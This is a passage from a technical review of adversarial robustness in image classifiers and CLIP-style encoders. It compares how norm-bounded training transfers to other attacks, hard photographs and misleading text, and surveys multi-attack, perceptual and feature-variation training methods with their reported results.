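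A network's ℓ_∞ accuracy is a poor predictor of its accuracy under other norms. Singh and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S that another group had trained for the same number of epochs with the same number of attack steps. Their ℓ_∞ accuracies were close, at 35.5% and 36.6%, but their ℓ_2 accuracies were 18.2% and 41.4%. Changes to the training can also raise accuracy under one norm while lowering it under others. Heavier random editing of the training images raised the patch-based ConvNeXt-T's ℓ_∞ accuracy by 4.9 points but lowered its ℓ_2 and ℓ_1 accuracy by about four points each.

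Scale helps with all three norms. Wang, Li and colleagues trained AdvXL's ViT-g only against ℓ_∞ changes. With the same three budgets, it scored 71.0% under ℓ_∞, 70.4% under ℓ_2 and 46.7% under ℓ_1. Their code page lists 69.8%, 69.8% and 46.0% for the slightly weaker ViT-H. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the ordinary ViT-B/16 failed on most pictures at an eighth of this ℓ_2 budget.

Part of AdvXL's lead over the networks in the table probably comes from image size, since its training ended on images 336 pixels wide. A fixed ℓ_2 or ℓ_1 budget is spread over more colour values in a larger image, which weakens the attack. When Singh and colleagues' largest ConvNeXt classified images at 320 pixels instead of 224, its ℓ_2 accuracy rose from 47.0% to 56.2% and its ℓ_1 accuracy from 22.2% to 33.8%, with no further training. In a separate test, they raised the ℓ_2 budget in proportion to image width,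 and the gain almost disappeared. Wang, Li and colleagues make a fair comparison by using the 320-pixel results, and AdvXL still leads by 14.2 points under ℓ_2 and 12.9 under ℓ_1.

ℓ_1 attacks do the most damage, perhaps because their budget favours large changes to a few pixels, which ℓ_∞ training never includes. The ℓ_2 budget, when spread evenly over a picture, changes each pixel by much less than the ℓ_∞ limit used in training.

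A patch such as a sticker is the same type of change as an ℓ_1 perturbation, but one that covers 50 by 50 pixels can have an ℓ_1 size of 7,500, a hundred times the budget in these tests. An ℓ_1 accuracy of 46.7% is therefore no evidence that an encoder withstands patches.

### Hard photographs without any attack

ImageNet-A tests an encoder on unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 networks misclassified. Wang, Xie and colleagues used it to compare ordinary and robust CLIP encoders. The last row of the table shows an ordinary encoder from *CLIPA-v2* (Li, Wang and Xie, 2023), trained with the same network size, final image width and source of images as ΔCLIP. The right-hand column averages results on ImageNet-A and four other sets that differ from ImageNet: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and a set of sketches.

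| Encoder | Pretraining data | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's private set | 75.5% | 70.8% | 71.4% |
| FARE-2 | Same, then ImageNet | 74.5% | 40.6% | 61.3% |
| FARE-4 | Same, then ImageNet | 70.8% | 23.7% | 53.3% |
| TeCoA-2 | Same, then ImageNet | 80.1% | 32.5% | 57.8% |
| TeCoA-4 | Same, then ImageNet | 74.9% | 19.8% | 50.4% |
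| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, not robust | LAION-400M | 72.8% | 46.5% | 63.3% |
| ΔCLIP ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 74.8% | 46.1% | 67.1% |
| CLIPA-v2 ViT-H/14, not robust | DataComp-1B | 81.8% | 82.7% | 80.6% |

FARE-4 and TeCoA-4 were 47 and 51 points less accurate on ImageNet-A than the encoder they started from. Norm-bounded training therefore makes the test set attack, which uses unaltered photographs, much easier.

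This loss is far too large to be explained by fine-tuning on ImageNet without attacks. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) measured the effect of such fine-tuning on three ViT-L/14 models, using the same five sets. The average stayed at 64% for one model and 66% for another, and fell from 76% to 71% for the third. FARE-4's average is 18 points below the original CLIP's, and TeCoA-4's is 21 points below. The comparison is imperfect because the three models fine-tuned without attacks started from other pretraining data.

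Comparing training budgets gives more direct evidence. FARE-2 and FARE-4 differ only in their budget, and doubling it from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered the ImageNet-A score by 17 points. For TeCoA, the score fell by 13 points. The size of the perturbations clearly matters, though fine-tuning on a narrow set of images may also make the damage worse.

ΔCLIP was trained on web images instead of ImageNet, and its 46.1% on ImageNet-A is about twice the score of FARE-4 or TeCoA-4. But comparing it with OpenAI's CLIP is misleading, because OpenAI's data seems unusually well suited to ImageNet-A. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) lists two small CLIP models with the same design and almost the same ImageNet accuracy. The one trained on OpenAI's data scored 31.4% on ImageNet-A, compared with 21.6% for the one trained on LAION-400M. Among larger models,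 ΔCLIP does about as well as the ordinary LAION-400M encoder.

The closest ordinary counterpart to Li and colleagues' model is CLIPA-v2, which beats it by 36.6 points on ImageNet-A but by only 7.0 on ImageNet. Besides training on attacks, Li and colleagues showed their model two and a half times as many small images in the first stage and used different captions. Those other differences are unlikely to explain most of the gap, since even a version of CLIPA-v2 that started on smaller images and skipped the 336-pixel stage scored 76.2%. Adversarial training from the start therefore seems to greatly reduce accuracy on these photographs too.

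The loss of accuracy is much smaller on some other kinds of image. ΔCLIP is only three points behind CLIPA-v2 on the drawings and paintings of ImageNet-R, and 14 points behind on ObjectNet. The loss may therefore be acceptable in a product that handles artwork but not in one that handles cluttered snapshots.

An attacker can also start from a hard photograph and add noise. With ℓ_∞ noise of 4/255 on ImageNet-A, accuracy fell to 21.6% for ΔCLIP, 3.0% for TeCoA-4 and 2.6% for FARE-4. All three did far better under the same noise on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so robust accuracy on ImageNet greatly overstates accuracy against an attacker who can also choose the picture.

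### Misleading words

In Jia and colleagues' audit from April 2026, robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP on ImageNet-A and on photographs with misleading labels attached. As a group, the six robust encoders, four trained with FARE and two with TeCoA, scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A, not far from the 29% that the four FARE and TeCoA encoders average in Wang, Xie and colleagues' results. Robust CLIP's maps of the image regions that most influenced each answer were smoother than ordinary CLIP's, but the written words still affected them.

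Jia and colleagues conclude that robust CLIP can amplify such weaknesses. They report only the share of correct answers, which isn't enough to establish this for written words. Robust CLIP is worse at recognising difficult photographs in general, so it might misclassify many of these objects even without the label. To isolate the label's effect, a tester could photograph each object with and without its label, or count how often the wrong answer matches the written word.

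The audit's result may also not hold for encoders with large-scale adversarial pretraining, such as ΔCLIP, because all six robust encoders it tested are versions of OpenAI's CLIP that were adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. SigLIP 2 did best in the audit, which is a reason to start from it when misleading words are the main threat. But the audit included no adversarially trained version of SigLIP 2, so it does not show how SigLIP 2 would perform after such training.

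Wang, Xie and colleagues used PGD-style attacks to make their own robust vision-language model produce the sentence "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing." With an ℓ_∞ budget of 16/255, some of the altered pictures seemed to contain parts of that sentence in visible letters. The attack followed the model's gradients and was not designed to draw letters, but some of the changes that moved the model towards the sentence looked like writing.

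This is partly encouraging, because the attack on the robust model had to use something that people can also see and read, while the noise that fools an ordinary encoder usually means nothing to them. But an attacker can simply write on the picture, and norm-bounded training does not defend against that. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest also training on images with misleading text. Their evidence is a few example pictures, without a count.

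### Generated images that divide two robust networks

An encoder could resist noise added to any photograph and still place the boundaries between classes differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, by Itay Reznik and three colleagues, tested this in November 2026 with images that make two robust networks disagree. It used four ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-101, a ViT-B, a ConvNeXt-L and a Swin-L, all trained against ℓ_∞ changes of up to 4/255. Under AutoAttack at that budget, they keep between 42% and 62% accuracy.

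To make an image, the experimenters pick two of the networks and two classes, A and B, such as "lion" and "race car". They then search the inputs of an image generator, BigGAN, for a picture x that minimises

L = −log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign. The loss is low only when the first network is confident of A and the second is confident of B. The search is evolutionary. It tries 22 candidates at a time, keeps adjusting the range it samples from according to the results, and stops after at most 500 rounds. It needs no gradients, so a network whose gradients are uninformative gains no advantage.

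Eight classes give 56 ordered pairs, and four networks give six unordered pairs. With three images for each combination, the set has 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. Sixty people each saw 168 of them, chose between the two labels and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Every image received ten judgements.

| Network | Agreement with people on images made to divide it from another network |
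|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |

These figures average 50.0% because of the experiment's design. On every image, one network answers A and the other B, so each human answer agrees with exactly one of them. The average would be 50% even if all four networks were very close to human vision.

The four percentages can show whether one network is closer to people than the others, but not how close the networks are as a group. Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one network's predictions, with a realistic amount of disagreement between individuals. That network agreed with the simulated participants about 85% to 88% of the time, which would leave an average of about 38% for the other three. In the real experiment, no network stood out in this way, even on images where all ten people gave the same answer,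 so none of the four is much closer to people than the others.

The stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers from RobustBench that were not used to make the images. On average, they matched individual participants' judgements 67.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time on average. The gap of 14 points has a 95% confidence interval of 11.9 to 16.0, and the best of the 17 networks reached 73.2%, still below the human average. The four original networks had similar match rates, 65% to 72%, when each was tested on images made to divide the other three.

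Across the 17 networks, higher robust accuracy was not associated with closer agreement, but a study of so few could easily miss a moderate relationship.

The images were also selected to confuse robust classifiers. The 17 networks resemble the original four in design and training, so they probably confuse some of the same images, and the gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs. All 21 networks are ImageNet classifiers, so foundation-scale encoders such as ΔCLIP were not tested.

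The most important omission for judging adversarial training is an ordinary network for comparison. Without one, we can't tell whether adversarial training raised or lowered the 67.3%. The experiment shows that robust classifiers still differ from people, but not that robust training fails to bring them closer.

### Evidence that robust networks see more like people

Reznik and colleagues review several earlier studies that compare robust networks with ordinary ones or with biological vision, and the results favour adversarial training. When researchers optimise a picture to change the output of an adversarially trained network, the change often affects what people see in it too. Similar pictures can also alter activity in the visual areas of monkeys' brains, and a 2026 study found that adversarially trained networks allowed stronger control of this activity than ordinary ones. The writing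 that appeared in the attacks on Wang, Xie and colleagues' model fits this pattern.

A 2020 experiment by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte comes closest to supplying the missing comparison. Using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, they made images that ordinary and robust networks classified differently, and people tended to agree with the robust network. When they made images that two robust networks classified differently, people often could not recognise anything in them. The experiment used small images and searched over pixels directly, so its results may not apply to the generated images in the 2026 study.

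The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Adversarial training can make a network respond to more of the features that people use without giving it the same boundaries between classes as people have. The loss penalises wrong answers only within a small distance of the training photographs. A generated picture halfway between a lion and a race car is much farther away than that, so the network isn't trained on which label a person would choose for it.

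### Which kinds of transfer have support

| Change to the picture | Effect of training against ℓ_∞ noise | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ_2 noise | Large protection | AutoAttack on many networks, including AdvXL |
| ℓ_1 noise | Partial protection, which varies greatly with the architecture | The same tests |
| Warps, snow and other adjustable changes | Some protection at small training budgets, less at large ones | ImageNet-UA, on classifiers much smaller than AdvXL |
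| Hard natural photographs | Harm, severe for FARE and TeCoA | Comparisons with closely matched ordinary encoders |
| Misleading words | No benefit found, possible harm | One audit, with no adversarially pretrained encoders |
| Images from a generator | Unknown | Agreement with people is incomplete, but no ordinary network took the same test |

A developer who trains an encoder to resist pixel noise can expect some of that protection to extend to perturbations bounded in other norms, but should measure ImageNet-A accuracy before and after adversarial training to see how much the training lowers it. Measuring robust accuracy in a norm ball cannot replace testing the encoder against stickers, written words or generated images.

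## Training for attacks that are not known in advance

Training against pixel noise does not reliably protect an encoder from warps, recolouring or written words, and a developer rarely knows which an attacker will choose. The developer can train on several kinds of attack together, adding new ones as they become known, replace the pixel norm with a learned measure of visible difference, or penalise the network when the training attack changes its features a lot. These methods have all helped small classifiers, but hardly anyone has tried them on encoders as large as CLIP.

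### Training on several attacks together

Suppose a developer has a list of n attacks, each with its own perturbation set Sᵢ(x). Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compare two ways to train on the whole list. The average objective minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ [ max over x′ in Sᵢ(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ],

and the worst-case objective minimises

maxᵢ [ max over x′ in Sᵢ(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ],

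in both cases averaged over the training pictures. If three attacks on a picture reach losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0, the average objective counts 0.9, and the weight update responds to all three altered copies. The worst-case objective counts 2.0 and responds only to the most harmful copy. An attacker who can choose the method will choose that one too, so the worst-case objective suits security better. The matching test score is union accuracy, the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly under every attack on the list.

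Resistance to one attack can rule out resistance to another. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. Each example has one strong feature, which usually equals the class, and d weak features, which are mostly noise but shifted towards the class by a small amount η. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, the weak features of a class +1 example add up to 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of their sum matches the class about 98% of the time.

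An attacker with an ℓ_1 budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can move the sum by only 2. An attacker with an ℓ_∞ budget of 0.04 hardly affects the strong feature but can lower every weak one, which takes the average sum from 200 to −200. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore fails against the ℓ_1 attack, and one that relies on the sum fails against the ℓ_∞ attack. By the theorem, no classifier can have an average error below 50% under the two attacks, the same error as always giving one answer. A similar proof covers ℓ_∞ noise paired with rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones.

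Results on real images are less extreme. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on several attacks usually made 5 to 10% more errors than networks trained on each attack separately. The true increase may be larger, because *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention restarting their attacks from several random points. One MNIST network trained on ℓ_1, ℓ_2 and ℓ_∞ attacks seemed to resist all three, but attacks that use no gradients cut its accuracy to 52%. Training had made the gradients useless to the ℓ_1 and ℓ_2 attacks without making the network robust to those perturbations.

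A list of attacks also leaves out their combinations. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker split the budget between ℓ_∞ noise and a rotation or shift. They proved that this mixture can do more harm than letting the attacker choose either one alone, even to a linear classifier, and they found the same with neural networks. Mixing two kinds of norm-bounded noise gave the attacker no such advantage.

### Adding attacks as they appear

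Both objectives run every attack on every picture, so training time grows with the length of the list. A cheaper approach starts from a network that already resists one attack and uses a single attack for each batch of pictures. Croce and Hein, in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021), developed a method of this kind for norm-bounded attacks. It picks attack i with probability

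eᵢ / Σⱼ eⱼ,

where eᵢ is the running average of the network's error under that attack. If the averages for three attacks are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, the third attack gets half of the batches. Training thus concentrates on the network's weakest point, and each batch takes no longer than in training against a single attack.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* applies this rule to a company that has already deployed a robust classifier when someone publishes a new attack. The company wants to update the classifier quickly without losing its existing protection. The main experiment first trains a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ_2 noise. It then introduces warps, ℓ_∞ noise and recolouring one at a time, fine-tuning the network for ten epochs after each is introduced.

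Fine-tuning the network on the newest attack alone reduced its accuracy under earlier ones. Accuracy under ℓ_2 noise fell from 69.7% to 45.5% after training on warps, and accuracy under warps fell from 54.5% to 11.2% after training on ℓ_∞ noise. Penalizing the distance between the network's outputs for the clean and attacked versions of a picture made both drops smaller. With the penalty, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 62.2% under ℓ_2 noise and from 61.5% to 47.3% under warps.

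The next table compares the full sequence, using this penalty and Croce and Hein's sampling rule, to networks trained on all four attacks from the start. Times in the first three rows include only training up to the best epoch.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Average under four attacks | Union accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case objective | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 |
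| Average objective | 87.8% | 54.5% | 30.4% | 51.6 |
| One random attack per batch | 86.3% | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13.2 |
| Attacks added in sequence | 87.6% | 58.9% | 34.9% | 26.9 |

The sequence took less than half as long as worst-case training and came within 2.5 points of worst-case training's union accuracy. On CIFAR-100 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch did better than the sequence.

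Much of the benefit also came before any new attack was introduced. Adding the penalty alone during the first round of training on ℓ_2 noise raised union accuracy over the four attacks from 1.2% to 31.3%. The three rounds of fine-tuning then added fewer than four percentage points.

Joint training suits developers whose threat model includes only a few attacks, who have an effective search method for each, and who can update their product when a new attack appears. It is less suitable for makers of public encoders, who cannot update every copy after releasing the weights.

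### Perceptual distance in place of a pixel norm

Instead of listing attacks, a developer can train against a single perturbation set that contains every change people would fail to notice. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, approximate this set with LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. Zhang and colleagues had proposed LPIPS in 2018, after finding that the internal activations of an image classifier match human judgements of similarity well. The calculation has four steps:

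1. Pass a picture through a trained convolutional network and record the output of every layer. Each layer gives a grid of w × h positions, with a list of numbers at each position.
2. Rescale the list at each position to length 1.
3. Divide everything in a layer by √(wh), so that layers with large grids do not dominate.
4. Join the results from all layers into one long vector, φ(x).

The distance between two pictures is

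d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

For example, in a single layer with four positions and two activations at each, an edit might change one position from (3, 4) to (4, 3). The rescaled values then change from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6). The squared difference is 0.08, dividing by the four positions gives 0.02, and the distance is √0.02, or about 0.14. If the edit had changed (3, 4) to (6, 8), the distance would be zero, because rescaling keeps the relative sizes of the activations and discards their overall size. The original LPIPS also weights the activations to fit human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues leave the weights out.

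The neural perceptual threat model allows any image x′ whose neural perceptual distance from the original, d(x, x′), is at most ε. Adding a sticker or a written word visibly changes the image, so the altered image falls outside this set even when its correct label stays the same.

Searching the set is harder than searching a norm ball, because neither the best small step nor the return to the allowed set has a cheap formula. Laidlaw and colleagues offer two attacks. Perceptual PGD treats φ as linear near the current picture. If J is the matrix of φ's derivatives with respect to the pixels, the best step is proportional to

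(JᵀJ)⁻¹ ∇L,

which favours pixel changes that raise the loss while hardly moving φ. Computing this exactly would take too long, so the attack approximates both the step and the projection.

The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, or LPA, replaces the limit with a penalty and maximises

L(f(x′), y) − λ max(0, d(x, x′) − ε).

The penalty is zero inside the set and grows with the distance outside it. LPA adjusts λ until it finds an adversarial image within the limit. A faster version skips the adjustment and the final projection, so some of its images exceed the limit, but this matters little for training.

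Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses the fast attack inside the usual min-max training loop and takes nearly the same time as training on pixel noise. The activations can come from a separate network, such as AlexNet, or from the network being trained.

### A human study and five unseen attacks

To test whether LPIPS matches what people see, Laidlaw and colleagues showed ImageNet photographs and attacked copies to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers saw each picture for one second, with a quarter-second gap between the two, and said whether the pictures were the same or different. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three strengths. As a check, it included some identical pairs, and workers called only 4.1% of these different.

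When LPIPS used activations from AlexNet, an attack's average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with its share of "different" answers. This is strong evidence that LPIPS can put different kinds of attack on one scale, which pixel norms can't do. But the correlation is between averages, so it doesn't show that LPIPS is accurate for each picture, and an attacker searches for the pictures where it is inaccurate.

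The main test of PAT used ResNet-50 networks and ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class. The table gives accuracy under LPA and under five attacks that PAT did not use in training.

| Training | Clean | ℓ_∞ | ℓ_2 | JPEG | Warps | Recolouring | Union of the five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ_∞ noise | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ_2 noise | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
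| One of the five at random | 78.6% | 38.3% | 26.4% | 61.3% | 1.4% | 32.5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| PAT, activations from AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% | 1.6% |
| PAT, activations from the network itself | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

PAT raised union accuracy from 12.3% to 32.5%, mostly by protecting against warps. On CIFAR-10, with four attacks, PAT reached 27.8% using AlexNet's activations and 21.9% using the network's own. Worst-case training on the same four attacks reached 21.4% and took four times as long. However, the AlexNet version of PAT had a clean accuracy of only 71.6%, compared with 84.0% for worst-case training.

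Picking one attack at random for each batch gave union accuracies of only 0.9% and 0.7% on the two datasets here, but 30.8% on CIFAR-10 in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. The earlier study, which had the lower accuracies, allowed twice as much ℓ_2 noise. That cannot fully explain the difference, because its randomly trained networks failed mainly on warps. A developer who uses random selection should check accuracy on each attack separately.

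Calling the five attacks "unseen" needs some care, because PAT had trained on many similar changes. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) point out in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* that the LPIPS attack is stronger than the others and covers a large part of what they can do. PAT has much less of an advantage on ImageNet-UA, which includes more visible attacks such as snow and coloured polygons. It scored only about one point more there than the best norm-trained network, according to the benchmark's table.

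In the LPA column, even the most robust network classified only 2.4% of pictures correctly, although the attack searches the same kind of set the network had trained on. The fast attack used in training may be too weak to prepare a network for the full one.

PAT is the better choice when the attacker must avoid notice and could alter the image in many ways. Gilmer and colleagues found no real attacker who needs an undetectable change, so few products face exactly this threat. PAT's set of allowed changes is still useful for training because it covers faint noise, small warps and mild recolouring without a separate search for each.

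### A distance that is itself open to attack

LPIPS distances come from a neural network, so an attacker can manipulate them too. Perceptual training is therefore somewhat circular, since it uses one fragile network to determine which changes another must resist. If a picture looks clearly different to people but is close to the original in LPIPS, training teaches the network to ignore a change that may alter the label. If a picture looks unchanged but is far from the original in LPIPS, training excludes it and gives no protection against it.

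The human study partly addresses the concern about visible changes because it included images from LPA and perceptual PGD, which both search for weaknesses within the LPIPS limit. It did not look for unnoticeable changes with a large LPIPS distance.

Later work tried to make the distance itself robust. *R-LPIPS* (2023) adversarially trains the weights that LPIPS puts on AlexNet's activations, but it leaves AlexNet unchanged and offers no guarantee. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) uses a network whose output never changes by more than its input does, measured in ℓ_2. This makes it possible to prove that a comparison holds for every change within an ℓ_2 ball.

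Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, took their distance from large encoders that had already had adversarial training. For an encoder φ, it is

d(x₁, x₂) = √(1 − cos(φ(x₁), φ(x₂))).

They fine-tuned CLIP and DINO encoders with FARE or TeCoA against ℓ_∞ noise of 4/255. They then tested the distances on NIGHTS, a dataset in which people chose which of two pictures looks more like a reference picture. The score is the percentage of cases in which the picture people chose is also the closer one by the distance, so guessing would score 50%. The attacker alters the reference picture.

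| Source of the distance | No attack | ℓ_∞ noise, 4/255 | ℓ_2 noise, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim, three encoders fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The same CLIP after FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 66.1% |
| The same CLIP after TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% |
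| DINO ViT-B/16 | 90.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| The same DINO after FARE | 90.9% | 72.2% | 73.2% |

Adversarial fine-tuning made the encoders agree with people more often even without an attack, although it lowers accuracy on hard photographs. Croce and colleagues suggest that it suppresses meaningless features and strengthens those that reflect shape and content. The results were weaker on BAPPS, a dataset of small, distorted image patches. The TeCoA version of CLIP agreed with people on 74.1% of clean BAPPS comparisons but only 26.8% under an ℓ_∞ attack, which could still reverse most of its choices.

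The robust distances are already useful for filtering. Croce and colleagues built a detector of pornographic images that labels each picture by its nearest neighbour among 1,500 examples. With ordinary CLIP, ℓ_∞ noise of 8/255 cut the share of unsafe pictures it caught from 91.6% to 4.2%. With the FARE version, the share fell from 92.2% to 75.0%. The TeCoA version caught only 79.0% of unsafe pictures even without an attack, although it had done better on NIGHTS, so agreement with people on one dataset is a poor guide to which distance will work best in a product.

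These results weaken the circularity objection but do not remove it. The new distances come from training against ℓ_∞ noise, and Croce and colleagues attacked them only with ℓ_∞ and ℓ_2 noise. Nobody has shown that they also resist warps and recolourings, the changes that a perceptual set should handle better than a norm ball. *R-LPIPS* leaves its use in perceptual training to future work, and no published work appears to have trained a classifier or an encoder with any of the robust distances.

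A distance based only on the final embedding may also be too coarse for training. When Croce and colleagues reconstructed images from the embeddings of a robust CLIP, some came out mirrored or slightly shifted. A perturbation set built on that distance might therefore include mirror images, which are harmless for a photograph of a dog but can turn a "b" into a "d".

### Limiting how far features can move

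The penalty that reduced forgetting belongs to a broader approach, in which the developer keeps the training attack and changes what the network learns from it. Dai and colleagues split a classifier into a feature extractor h and a top layer that turns features into class scores. They define the variation of h over a perturbation set S as

V(h, S) = average over x of [ max over x₁, x₂ in S(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ].

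In words, it is the greatest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of the same picture, averaged over pictures.

Now let S be the training attack and T an unknown attack that can do everything S can and more. Write L_S and L_T for the network's average loss under the worst changes from each set. Dai and colleagues prove that

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ σ V(h, T).

Here σ limits how much the top layer can magnify a change in the features, and ρ limits how much the loss can magnify a change in the scores. The worst picture in S also belongs to T, so its features lie no further from those of the worst picture in T than the variation allows. The top layer and the loss can magnify that distance by at most σ and ρ, respectively. If the features hardly move under the new attack, the loss can't be much higher than it was in training.

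The developer can't measure V(h, T), because T is unknown. The bound becomes usable only if there is a function s, called an expansion function, with

V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S))

for every feature extractor that the chosen network design can represent. The function must increase with V(h, S) and shrink to zero with it. Lowering the variation under the training attack then lowers the bound for the unknown one.

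Dai and colleagues therefore add the variation to the training loss, multiplied by a weight λ:

L(x′, y) + λ max over x₁, x₂ in S(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂,

where x′ is the attacked picture. Suppose there are two features, and the two most distant versions of a picture have features (3, 1) and (0, −3). They are √(3² + 4²) = 5 apart. With λ = 0.1 and an attack loss of 0.9, the total is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. Another network with an attack loss of 1.0 and a variation of 2 has a total of 1.2. Training prefers the second network, although it does slightly worse against the training attack.

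The loss term is essential, because a network that gives every picture the same features has zero variation but is useless. The closely related penalty in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries* measures the greatest distance between the features of the clean picture and those of an altered version, instead of the distance between two altered versions. In the example, if the clean features are (2, 0), that distance is √13, or about 3.6. Variation is never more than twice this distance.

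### What the bound assumes

The bound depends on the unknown attack through the function s. If training uses no attack, V(h, S) is zero for every network while V(h, T) can be large, so no suitable s exists. Dai and colleagues prove that one exists for linear features and norm-bounded attacks, provided the features do not stretch some directions far more than others. They say it is unclear whether one exists for neural networks in general.

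A flexible network could give almost the same features to every noisy version of a picture, but quite different features to the same picture with a sticker on it. Low variation under noise then couldn't be used to predict how much a sticker changes the features, and the bound would not apply.

For familiar attacks, Dai and colleagues estimated s from 315 snapshots of ResNet-18 networks during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Doubling the ℓ_∞ budget from 8/255 to 16/255 multiplied the variation by at most 1.72. Adding ℓ_∞ noise to an ℓ_2 training attack multiplied it by up to 16, whereas adding ℓ_2 noise to an ℓ_∞ training attack did not increase it. At these budgets, ℓ_∞ noise is therefore the better attack to train on if the developer expects both. But measuring these factors requires running the new attack, so they can't be known for an attack that nobody has invented.

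Even with a measured factor, the bound is loose. In this setting ρσ is √2. A network without the penalty had a training-attack loss of 0.93 and a variation of 4.90, so under the doubled budget the bound allows a loss of

0.93 + √2 × 1.72 × 4.90 ≈ 12.85.

Without the penalty, the measured loss was 2.44. With it, the training-attack loss was 1.26 and the variation was 0.98, which gives a bound of 3.64. The measured loss in this case was 1.76. The bound is correctly lower for the network with less variation, but it does not predict the loss itself.

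### Results with the variation penalty

The penalty improved union accuracy in every comparison below. The first three rows use somewhat larger norm budgets than the last two, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Data and training attack | Clean accuracy, without → with the penalty | Union accuracy, without → with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ_∞ noise | 82.8% → 72.9% | 2.5% → 12.6% |
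| CIFAR-10, ℓ_2 noise | 88.5% → 85.2% | 0.3% → 11.8% |
| ImageNette, ℓ_∞ noise | 80.6% → 78.0% | 25.7% → 31.8% |
| CIFAR-10, PAT with a limit of 0.5 | 86.6% → 85.1% | 2.1% → 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10, PAT with a limit of 1 | 71.6% → 72.5% | 27.8% → 28.8% |

The fourth row is the most useful. Without the penalty, PAT needed a large perceptual limit to protect against all the listed attacks, and clean accuracy fell to about 72%. With the penalty, a smaller limit gave nearly the same union accuracy and kept clean accuracy at 85.1%. The penalty also raised accuracy under LPA from 2.2% to 29.7% and improved PAT's score on ImageNet-UA.

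A developer who knows the attacks should usually still train on them. Dai and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 on all the attacks in their test, and it reached a union accuracy of 27.2%. The best ResNet-18 trained with the variation penalty reached 11.3% on the same attacks. The penalty is meant for cases where some attacks remain unknown or the training program can run only one kind of attack.

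These methods are still far from giving general protection, as tests on longer lists of attacks show. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries* tested CIFAR-10 networks against twelve attacks, including the eight behind UA2. Ordinary ℓ_∞ training gave an average accuracy of 48.7% but a union accuracy of only 1.3%. The best penalty, which compared each clean picture with a randomly noisy copy and so needed no extra search, raised union accuracy to 8.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 85.5% to 78.0%. Random noise worked only in the first round of training. During later fine-tuning on new attacks, it often reduced union accuracy, and the developer had to search for the most harmful change again.

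### The gap between these tests and CLIP

All of this evidence comes from small classifiers.

| Method | Largest test in these studies |
|---|---|
| Worst-case training on several attacks | ResNet-18 on ImageNette, with 10 classes |
| One random attack per batch | ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100 |
| Perceptual adversarial training | ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100 |
| Variation penalty with norm-bounded training | ResNet-18 on ImageNette |
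| Variation penalty with PAT | The 100-class subset of ImageNet-UA |

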